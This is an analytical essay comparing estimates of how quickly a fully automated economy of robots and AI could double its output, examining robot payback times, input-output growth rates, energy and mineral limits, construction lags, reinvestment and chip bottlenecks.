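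Nearly all of the spread in payback times comes from the price of the robot. The three values for a year's work differ by less than 10%, and if Binder's robot cost $100,000, its payback time would be 4.6 months. The values agree partly by luck, because the estimates with lower pay also have higher robot output. The lowest pay with simple round-the-clock work would give $175,000 a year, and the highest pay with sixfold output would give $360,000. The payback time for a $100,000 robot would then be between about three and seven months.

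Construction lags would narrow the spread further. With a one-year lag between spending and output, the growth formula gives a doubling time of about nine months for a five-month payback and five months for a six-week payback. Cutting the payback time by more than two-thirds would therefore cut the doubling time by less than half.

Binder bases his $30,000 figure on what humanoids should cost once manufacturers make them in the same numbers as cars. He notes that the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, already costs about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus at $20,000. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* he puts the present cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the payback time would be nine months.

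Manufacturers could reach the lower price as they gain experience. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number installed has doubled, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robots could follow a similar curve from a starting total of about 100,000. On that curve, the price would fall from $100,000 to $30,000 after 5.4 doublings, when the industry would have built about 4 million robots. The industry would therefore reach a six-week payback well after its start.

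Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to get cheaper as producers gain experience. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before their cost halved and their growth rate doubled. They have no trustworthy data for robots, so they use data from other industries, where halving the cost took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. The one figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. One reader argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall faster. Davidson and Hadshar expected a one-time gain from this, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before.

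### The cost of the robot's brain and its installation

A robot's price usually covers only its body, and Davidson and Hadshar assume a limitless supply of AI to direct it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder estimates the price of the computing, which allows a rough check. An AI server with eight chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and performs about 30 thousand trillion operations a second. Binder uses an estimate that one thousand trillion a second is probably enough to match a human brain. Computing for a robot running nonstop would then cost about $14,000, raising the payback time for a $30,000 robot from six weeks to nearly nine.

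The plausible range for that estimate of the brain's needs spans four orders of magnitude. If a robot needed a hundred times the central figure, its computing would cost $1.4 million and the payback time would be more than five years. The uncertainty about computing is much greater than the disagreement about the price of robot bodies. Binder treats his central figure as a loose upper bound on what should be possible and expects the cost to keep falling, so costs at the high end would probably not last long. They could still delay the start of robot-driven growth if the first AI able to direct robots well were very expensive to run.

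None of the three payback calculations includes programming and installation, which are expensive even when the robot itself is fairly affordable. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that smaller manufacturers typically want robots to pay for themselves within one or two years. A payback time of a few months would be so much better than buyers now expect that it would attract a lot of outside investment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that robots could then multiply faster than their own earnings could fund, limited only by how fast factories could make them, until the market was full.

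### When a wage stops measuring value

All three calculations value a robot's work at what a person would earn for it. This is reasonable for the first few thousand robots, which would be too few to affect wages, but less so as their number grows, because competition among owners would lower the price of the work.

If the 13 million people in American manufacturing each work 2,000 hours a year, about 3 million robots running continuously could supply all their hours. That is fewer than the 4 million robots that the industry would have to build to reach a price of $30,000 on the solar curve. Owners would also send robots to building sites, farms and other countries, so wages might hold up for longer. But the wage for manual work may have fallen below $30 an hour by the time a robot costs $30,000. If it fell to $5 an hour, a $30,000 robot would take eight months to pay for itself, and a $100,000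 robot would take more than two years.

A critical reader raised a related objection, that cheap robot labour would make everything that labour works with scarcer, so the prices of land, energy and raw materials would soar. The authors replied that their estimate already includes the cost of resources, since it measures how long a dollar of physical capital takes to add a dollar of value, whether by mining or by manufacturing. They saw no reason to expect rising prices to outweigh innovation more often than in the past. This is a fair defence of the factory calculation, at least in principle, but it doesn't apply to the robot's payback time, which is calculated by valuing the robot's work at a worker's wage.

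### Machines, mines and power

Robots also need equipment to work with. American manufacturing has about $415,000 of physical capital per worker, four times the price of Davidson and Hadshar's robot and fourteen times the price of Binder's. The first robots could fill night shifts in existing plants, but later ones would need new equipment.

Including that equipment changes the result considerably. Suppose that each robot takes over one worker's job, and that longer hours raise the value added in that job from today's $200,000 a year to $340,000. A $100,000 robot and its equipment together cost $515,000 and pay for themselves in 18 months. Cutting the robot's price by 70%, to $30,000, shortens that only to 16 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy, where output still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten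 times Binder's central figures.

Even the factory calculation leaves out part of the supply chain, because value added excludes the materials that manufacturers buy. Mines and power stations would have to double too, and utilities need a lot of capital per dollar of output. Manufacturers also make food and medicine, so the sector's average return may be a poor guide to how fast machine-makers could reproduce their own equipment.

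One reader of the note objected that mines typically take more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The authors answered that a three-year construction time doesn't stop robots from doubling every year, because owners could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. They added that mines cost less than the rest of industry's capital. Their answer works if investors already know where to dig and commit to eight times today's mining capacity three years before they need it, but it doesn't address the decade of exploration.

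The doubling times also depend on reinvestment. In the same discussion, the authors said they had implicitly assumed owners would reinvest all output. Today's economy reinvests about a fifth, and at that rate the doublings would take five times as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a milder case, in which automated factories could double every two years but owners use only three-quarters of them to build more factories. The stock then grows to 1.75 times its size every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

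Energy might limit growth whatever robots cost. A solar panel takes between one and four years to generate the energy used to make another, according to a review that one reader cited, so an economy that ran only on today's panels would struggle to double in much less than a year. Another reader replied that no physical law fixes this figure, since some plants double in days on sunlight alone. That point matters for later growth, but Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the first doubling assumes today's technology. Builders could avoid the limit for a while by burning coal and gas, though they would have to build the power stations.

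## Estimates from national input-output tables

The payback calculations for robots and factories don't show whether mines, steelworks and power stations could double as quickly. Binder includes these industries by using national input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He estimates that an American economy run entirely by machines, using 2017 production methods and reinvesting everything, could double about once a year.

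### What the tables record

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Each column of an input-output table lists the inputs one industry uses. The aluminium column shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium, and the aircraft column shows how much aluminium goes into a dollar of aircraft. The US Census Bureau collects the data every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes several more years to assemble the tables, so the latest detailed ones describe 2017.

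Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise. That is accurate for a five-year projection, but Binder applies the method to an economy in which machinery's share of output would be sixteen times today's.

The tables cover what industries use up, such as steel and electricity, but leave out the buildings and machines they keep. Binder takes these from the Bureau's estimates of the equipment and structures each industry owns, divided into about 60 types such as trucks, computers and warehouses. He adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, which private firms rely on but don't own. That raises total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year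 and structures lose 2% to 4%, so part of each year's output has to go to replacing them before industry can expand.

Binder uses these figures to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. Vienneau (2014) had already applied the idea to robots in a blog post, *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*. He considered an economy that pays no wages and uses robots to produce robots, and observed that its input-output table would set a finite maximum growth rate. Binder adds American data to the calculation.

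### A worked example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. To make $x$ machines a year, the machine industry needs $1.0x$ machines in place and uses $0.2x$ units of energy a year. Each unit of yearly energy output needs 2.0 machines in place. The energy industry uses no energy itself, and nobody consumes anything. The total stock of machines the economy needs is

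$$K = 1.0x + 2.0 \times 0.2x = 1.4x$$

All $x$ new machines join the stock, so it grows at

$$g = \frac{x}{K} = \frac{1}{1.4} = 0.71 \text{ a year}$$

and doubles in a little under 12 months.

This rate holds only if 71% of the machines make more machines and 29% produce energy. If half of them produced energy, some of that energy would go to waste and the stock of machines would at first grow at 0.5 a year. Real economies start with far worse proportions than that and would need several years to correct them.

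The economy also has to replace machines that wear out. If 5% of the stock fails each year, the growth rate falls from 0.71 to 0.66.

Now suppose that a machine starts work half a year after the economy makes it. Leaving wear aside, the growth formula for factories with a lag applies here too:

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

where $a$ is the rate without a lag, 0.71, and $L$ is the lag of 0.5 years. The unknown $g$ appears on both sides, so the simplest method is to guess a value, work out the right-hand side, and adjust the guess until the two sides agree. They agree at 0.54. If 5% of the stock also wears out each year, the equation becomes $g + 0.05 = 0.71e^{-0.5g}$ and the answer is about 0.51, a doubling time of roughly 16 months.

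Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once. His equation is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where $x$ is now a list of every industry's yearly output. The table $A$ holds the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, $D$ holds its replacement needs, and $B$ holds the equipment and structures it must have in place. Each industry's output must therefore cover current use, replacement and expansion. A theorem about tables of this kind guarantees that just one growth rate works with every industry producing a positive amount, and the solution also gives the proportions in which the industries should stand.

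### Results for the American economy

To replace human workers, Binder adds two industries, robots and computing. Each industry buys computing in proportion to its total wages and robot bodies in proportion to its wages for physical work. At his central costs, a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 AI server does the cognitive work of about 130. He bases the robot industry's mix of inputs on those of existing industries, with 40% from machinery, 30% from electronics, 20% from motor vehicles and 10% from electrical equipment.

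The results depend on utilisation, the share of the week in which factories and equipment run. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives four levels of utilisation, based on a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce under different conditions. Binder revised the figures on 9 May 2026 to model the robot and computing industries more realistically, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

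| Utilisation | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central robot and computing costs | Growth per year, costs ten times higher | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 11.5 months |
| Emergency, near-continuous running | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10.5 months |
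| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 6.5 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two levels, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool. He assumes machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they run. If wear rose in step with output, the emergency rate would fall by only about 0.025, and the rate with no stops by about 0.09.

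Davidson and Hadshar's factories take 2.1 years to produce their own value, even with free labour. Binder's whole economy, including mines and power stations, takes about 1.6 years at current utilisation (1 divided by 0.61), partly because it has stopped making most consumer goods. Construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals' from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. These shares are at today's prices, which would change a great deal, and Binder advises against taking them literally.

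In Binder's Part 1, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. His August 2026 essay understates this effect when it says that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Growth slows because the economy takes longer to produce its own value. That takes about 14 months with free labour at emergency utilisation. Robots and computing add roughly one month at central costs, and about a year at ten times those costs.

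Computing could cost far more than that, because nobody knows precisely how much computation it takes to match a human brain. If computing accounts for between a third and a half of the extra month, a hundredfold increase in its cost would lengthen the doubling time to three or four years. This is a rough extrapolation, but the yearly doubling depends more on the central estimate of that computation than Binder's essay suggests.

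### Ore, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles every year would soon have to dig poorer ore and drill deeper wells. To test the effect, Binder raises the amount of capital that mines need per dollar of output. Metals have little effect on the result. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment, the emergency rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.75.

Copper is the metal of most concern. Ore mined in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and ore mined today contains about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Binder estimates that this would lower the ore grade to about 0.37% and raise the capital needed per tonne by 40%. If the economy were ten times its current size, the grade would be about 0.15% and the capital needed per tonne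 would be 3.3 times today's.

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium would probably replace most copper before concentrations fell that low. It already carries most long-distance power, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Binder puts the total effect of scarcer minerals over the first several doublings at about 0.02 a year, which he considers an overestimate because it ignores substitution. Gold may be harder to replace. One reader calculated that producing today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, though buyers would use much less at such prices.

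Oil is the serious constraint. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Binder attributes roughly 500 billion barrels of past use to building the equipment and structures that now exist. He estimates that building a second set would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including transport and other fuel use along the way. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than can now be recovered at an affordable cost. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in two years and by then have nearly exhausted the oil.

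Natural gas would last for about three doublings and coal for much longer, but burning that much coal would do catastrophic damage to the climate. One reader pointed out that refiners can also turn coal and gas into oil. Binder accepted that substitutes exist and said his limit applied only to today's methods. He also models an economy that stops burning fuel. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so he replaces three units of fuel with one of electricity, which raises total electricity demand by 42%. Assuming emergency utilisation and central labour costs, the model gives these rates.

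| Energy source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

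The last row is the basis for Binder's remark that electrification at today's costs would bring doubling times closer to two years than one. Batteries account for much of the slowdown, since solar panels without storage would allow a doubling time of 0.68 years at 2030 costs. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The doubling times in his solar rows are therefore too short unless batteries become much cheaper or factories can shut down at night.

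The headline estimate also effectively leaves out electrification. Binder doubles the capital needs of the mining and fuel industries to account for both poorer ore and the replacement of fossil fuels, which lowers the emergency rate to 0.70. His model of a solar and battery economy gives 0.45. Using the headline figure means assuming either that an automated economy would keep burning fossil fuels for its first few doublings or that clean power would become much cheaper than the 2030 projection.

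### Construction lags

The measured price of capital already includes the cost of waiting for it to be built. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year construction time raises a factory's effective cost by about 10%. The delay would matter much more in an economy that doubles in ten months, because output would more than double during those two years. Binder therefore adds the delay to his equation, as in the two-industry example. He treats structures and equipment separately and finds that they have about equal weight.

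Materials arrive throughout a construction project, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time. A factory that takes a year to build has an effective lag of six months. If equipment lags by about five weeks, the emergency rate is 0.66 per year with a six-month structure lag, 0.59 with a one-year lag and 0.48 with a two-year lag. Even the two-year lag, which corresponds to four-year construction projects, would leave a doubling time of about 17 months.

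In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder gives every industry its own lag and adds commissioning time for plants such as refineries, smelters and chip factories. The emergency rate is then 0.68, close to that of the simpler version. He assumes that AI eliminates the time regulators take and that robot crews working day and night match the fastest builds on record. He also leaves out waiting lists. For a power transformer, he counts only the three months or so it takes to make, not the wait of several years to get one. That is reasonable for an economy that has been expanding its transformer factories along with everything else, but in the first years buyers would still face the wait.

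Lags also reduce the benefit of better technology. In the two-industry economy without wear, halving the machines needed for every task would double the growth rate if new machines started work at once. With a half-year lag, the rate would rise by about two-thirds, from 0.54 to 0.91. With a two-year lag, it would rise by less than half.

Each row below includes the corrections in the rows above it. Here Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

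| Growth per year | Current utilisation | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fuel capital doubled | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

### Reinvesting only part of the output

The last row is the only one that depends on what people want. Binder takes it from a standard model of saving, in which the best growth rate for a society is

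$$g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\eta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Von Neumann growth rate, $\rho$ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results correspond to $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1.5$. At emergency utilisation that gives (0.59 − 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.33, which matches his 0.32 apart from rounding. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common value of $\eta$ was 1 and the average was 1.35. If $\eta$ were 1, people who cared about the future nearly as much as the present would reinvest almost everything.

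Binder's better-known estimate, that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, is faster than the one in the last row of the table. Halving the growth rate doubles the doubling time, so he must have started from 10 months, his emergency figure before adjusting for depletion and lags. With those adjustments made first, reinvesting half of output gives a doubling time of 28 months. For an economy running on solar power and batteries at 2030 costs, with the same lags and half of output reinvested, the doubling time is a little over three years.

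A reader of Part 1 asked why growth would not slow to match how fast people's wants grow, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other readers answered that owners could build for reasons other than consumption, such as an arms race or a religious project. Binder makes a similar argument from competition. If two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other half, the first will have about twice the second's output after two years. This is a good reason to expect rivals to reinvest heavily, but a weaker one where one government or company is already far ahead.

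Growth would be fast even without high reinvestment. If owners put only a fifth of output into new capacity, the corrected emergency rate would be about 0.12 a year and output would double about every six years. That is several times faster than the world economy grows today.

### Changing the production methods

American factories in 2017 used methods suited to expensive workers and cheap finance. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and returns on capital very high. Part 3 estimates how much faster growth could be if producers chose methods suited to those conditions, using only techniques that industry already has or once had.

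Binder is most confident in the change that removes what exists only for human employees. The largest savings come from offices, whether firms own or rent them. He removes some items entirely and takes a flat 10% off others, such as plants, which include bathrooms and parking. This raises the rate at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88.

Better management adds much less. The best tenth of American plants produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder cites research that attributes about a third of the differences between plants to management, research, computing and worker education, all of which AI might supply. This implies a gain of around 12% for a typical manufacturing industry. He assumes that half of the gain saves labour, which would already be cheap, so only the other half adds much to growth.

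Binder also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but he uses a different method, and his figures cast doubt on the two- to fourfold gain from management that Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate relies on. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence for a one-year doubling time than it seems.

Shorter-lived equipment could add more to the growth rate. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, output would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, so its owners would do better with something cheaper that lasted a few years. Foundations, power cables and furnace linings can't be made much cheaper this way, because their loads and temperatures determine how much material they need. Binder's limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude and aren't based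 on measurements. At those limits, shorter-lived equipment would add slightly less than 0.17 to the rate of 0.68, and about half of that would come from cheaper buildings.

Producers could also use more labour and fewer machines. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. When he lets each industry respond to that price, half of the industries cut their own machinery per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because economists estimated firms' responses from small wage changes, and here the price of labour falls by more than nine-tenths.

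Old production methods provide a check on this because real factories used them. Binder finds that the Von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill that employed fifty people in 1947 might employ five in 2017, but it needs much more equipment per ton. He has a computer choose the best recipe for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across the years. Steel and electricity hardly change, but accountants did very different work in 1947 than in 2017, so industries like accounting have to keep the methods of the same year as the economy they serve.

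| Methods, at emergency utilisation with compressed construction lags | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods unchanged | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without offices | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
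| Older methods for all comparable goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The fourth row is the best supported figure in that range because it compares goods in physical units, such as tons and kilowatt-hours, and uses only the change he trusts most. Higher rates depend on comparisons of inflation-adjusted sales, on Claude's estimates of durability, or on recently measured management gaps that Binder applies to 1940s factories. He did not recalculate depletion for the new methods. An economy that moved to solar power at 2030 costs would lose much of the gain.

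Some readers expect much faster growth. One argued that most industrial processes speed up as the machines get smaller, and that a miniature machine shop at a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. The reader admitted that motors and ovens don't follow this rule. Nobody has built such a shop.

### Which industries set the pace

The result for the whole economy does not show how fast each industry could reproduce on its own. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates payback times for single industries, including the inputs each needs indirectly. The economy cannot grow faster than 1 divided by any of these times.

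In the two-industry example, the energy industry needs 2.0 machines for each yearly unit of energy. Making those machines takes 0.4 units of energy, so energy has a payback time of 0.4 years and could grow at no more than 2.5 a year. The machine industry has a payback time of one year. The whole economy grows at 0.71 a year because it has to reproduce both industries.

| Industry | Payback time | Upper bound on growth per year |
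|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 |
| Whole economy | | 1.15 |

Every industry in this table could reproduce many times faster than the economy as a whole. The whole economy's rate of 1.15 is higher than Part 3's 0.88 for the same methods, presumably because it leaves out construction lags. Energy is the slowest industry, but others also limit growth, since the whole economy's rate would rise only to about 1.5 if energy cost nothing.

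When Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry's payback time rises from 30 days to 19 months. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and growth for the whole economy comes to 0.48 a year. In a solar economy, a forecaster would therefore learn more from the cost of panels than from further detail about factories.

### The quality of the data

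Binder wrote the series' appendices with heavy help from Claude and describes them as less polished than the main text. They contain the equations, the data sources and most of the conversions from accounts to physical needs, so an error there would affect the headline result. The best safeguard against such errors is the separate version he ran on data for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

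In the version based on OECD data, the free-labour rate at current utilisation ranges from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, leaving out two outliers, and averages 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54, below the 0.61 from the detailed American tables, probably because the OECD data has only 45 industries and averages fast ones with slow ones.

Ireland is an outlier, with a rate of 1.14, because multinational companies book profits there, which inflates its output relative to its factories. The same distortion could be present but less visible in the American figures, wherever an industry earns high profits on brands or patents. China is missing, although it installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Binder found no reliable Chinese data but would expect a somewhat faster rate there, since Chinese industry uses more labour.

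The age of the prices does not affect the estimated growth rate as long as every buyer pays the same price and each industry's products stay the same. If energy in the two-industry economy doubled in price, each machine would need $0.4 of energy instead of $0.2, but a dollar of energy output would require half as many machines, so the growth rate would stay at 0.71. Both conditions fail to some degree, because "machinery" in a self-copying economy would mean mostly machine tools and excavators, while the table averages these with everything else the industry makes. The capital data is even coarser. It covers about 70 groups of industries, and each of the 398 detailed industries uses the figure for its group. Binder also treats the economy as closed, so he in effect assumes that America could make its imported parts at home by American methods.

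Fixed recipes make the estimate too low in some respects, because they rule out substitution, such as aluminium for copper, and ignore the savings from producing in larger quantities. They can also make it too high, because they assume that an industry forty or a hundred times its present size would work as well as it does now, with no shortage of suitable sites or of any single critical part.

### The dispute over advanced chips

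Chip-making is the strongest candidate for such a critical part, and readers of Part 1 questioned Binder about it. One had expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year. Another thought this would depend on whether vastly more money could expand a very complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the limit after four doublings even if they were not at first. A third asked whether the problem was chips in general or only the most advanced ones, since expanding production of older designs might be far easier than making more of the machines that print the finest circuits.

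Binder replied, under the username djbinder, that chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back an economy whose industries are already in the right proportions, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He added that owners could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants earlier. He acknowledged that he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. He also assumed that AI systems would need about as much computation as a human brain. If they needed a thousand times more, he wrote, the cost could slow growth strongly, though he expected this to pass quickly as computing became cheaper.

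His argument about proportions is sound for the growth rate he calculates. If chip plants are a small part of its capital, an economy can build more of them than it needs without much loss. But an input-output table cannot show a shortage within one of its industries. It averages plants that make simple chips for washing machines with the few that make AI processors, and the ten-day payback time for computing is based on that average. The dispute is therefore still open for the early years, when an economy would have the chip plants it has now and need many more.

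## Models of the changeover and the capital it needs

Besides lacking chip plants, a newly automated economy would make far too little machinery and metal to double every year. To make more machinery, it would first have to build more machinery plants, and it could equip them only from the small amount of machinery it already produces.

Binder has modelled this changeover for 71 American industries. He also made a simpler version with a single equation, which shows how much the date of the changeover depends on how much investors put in.

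### A sector that starts from nothing

Suppose investors build an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes, so that its capital grows at a continuous rate $g$. The rest of the economy stays the same size and hands over a share $s$ of GDP each year in machines, buildings and materials. If $K$ is the sector's capital, counted in years of today's GDP, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + s$$

and a sector that starts from nothing has, after $t$ years,

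$$K(t) = \frac{s}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output needs $v$ dollars of capital, that happens when $K$ reaches $v$, so

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{s}\right)$$

With a growth rate of $g = 0.6$ a year, a capital-to-output ratio of $v = 3$ and investment of $s = 13\%$ of GDP, $gv/s$ is 13.8. The natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, so output doubles after 2.7/0.6 = 4.5 years. If investment is only 0.1% of GDP, output doubles after 12.5 years. Binder reports about five years and about twelve, respectively. The inputs here are illustrative. The growth rate is close to Binder's figures for current operating hours, and $v$ is rounded up from the ratio of America's fixed assets, roughly $50 trillion, to its 2017 GDP of about $19.5 trillion.

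| Share of GDP invested each year | Years to double, $g$ = 0.3 | $g$ = 0.6 | $g$ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years because the sector generates most of its own growth. A sector that receives half as much each year is always half the size, so it reaches any given size one doubling later, which is 14 months at a growth rate of 0.6. The date therefore depends on the logarithm of the investment. The growth rate has a much larger effect because it sets the length of every doubling. Halving the growth rate from 0.6 to 0.3 adds more than two years if investors put in 13% of GDP, and ten years if they put in 0.1%.

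The estimate is cautious because it sets $v$ at 3. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting all its output must produce 0.6 of the value of its capital each year, so it would match the old economy's output with capital worth only 1.7 years of GDP. With 13% of GDP invested in the sector each year, setting $v$ to 1.7 cuts the time needed from 4.5 years to 3.6.

But the formula is too optimistic about small investments. A tenth of a percent of American GDP is a little over $30 billion a year, about the price of one advanced chip plant. A sector that small could not make its own chips or steel at American costs, so it would have to sell some of its output to buy them, and would probably grow much more slowly until it was large. The twelve-year figure is best read as a lower limit for an investment this small.

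### A plan for 71 industries

In Binder's full model, which has no separate autonomous sector, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. Binder holds consumption of every product at today's level, so living standards don't fall, and net exports fixed, so the country has to make all its additional machines at home. He uses 71 industries because solving for the best path with all 398 takes too long. The coarser tables give slightly lower steady growth rates, 0.53 a year at current utilisation and 0.71 at emergency utilisation.

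The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. Whether the planner wants shoes or electricity, the early years go into expanding machinery, metals and construction. Economists have known since the 1950s that the fastest way to reach a distant production target is to move first to the proportions of output that grow fastest, expand in those proportions, and switch to the desired goods near the end. They call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey likewise gets on a motorway early and leaves it near the destination.

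Binder uses utilities, mainly electricity, to measure the size of the whole economy, since every industry needs energy.

| Case | Years to first doubling of utilities | Further years to second | Further years to third | Doubling time in steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at central costs, current utilisation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
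| Robots and computing at central costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Utilities start slowly partly because the planner has little spare capacity to redirect to them. By the third doubling, the economy is close to its steady pace. With the model's growth rate of 0.53, the one-equation version would put the first doubling at 4.9 years, compared with the model's 4.3. The results are close partly because two differences offset each other. The planner invests far more than the one-equation version, which caps outside investment at 13% of GDP, but the planner has to wait for the machine-makers to expand.

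Emergency utilisation raises the steady growth rate by a third but cuts the time to the first doubling by almost half. Longer hours immediately raise the output of the scarcest industries, such as machine tools, without any construction. In the first months there would be almost no robots, so people would have to work those hours. Binder expects that idle and underused factories would increase production and that more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The 2.4-year figure therefore depends on hiring many workers for night shifts, probably at high wages, when AI makes their jobs look temporary.

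Robots are a small part of the cost. Their number passes 20 million around year four, and at emergency utilisation it reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. If each does the work of four full-time employees, 20 million robots could replace about 80 million workers, or half of all Americans with jobs. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, those 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, much less than one year of American investment. The planner's wait is mostly for power stations and metalworks to be built.

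These years count from the day that machines can do every job, so they are not the delay between human-level AI and full automation.

### Construction time and saving

In the basic version, new factories and power stations start work as soon as the planner pays for them. Binder then adds construction lags and limits on saving, all at emergency utilisation. Each cell below gives the years until utilities first double, then the further years until they double again.

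| Largest share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by 1.7 years, more than three times as long as the lag itself. The planner needs machines to build machine factories, then those factories' output to build metalworks and power stations, so the delay recurs at every step. Binder also starts with no projects under way, so no new capacity opens during the first half-year. This is pessimistic, since a real economy always has some factories nearing completion.

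With half of GDP invested and a half-year lag, utilities double after 4.3 years and again after 2.3 more. Binder's summary for general readers gives about four years and another two. He also gets 4.3 years for the first doubling at current utilisation with no lag. With both current utilisation and a half-year lag, the first doubling would take longer than in either case. If the lag added the same 1.7 years, it would take about six.

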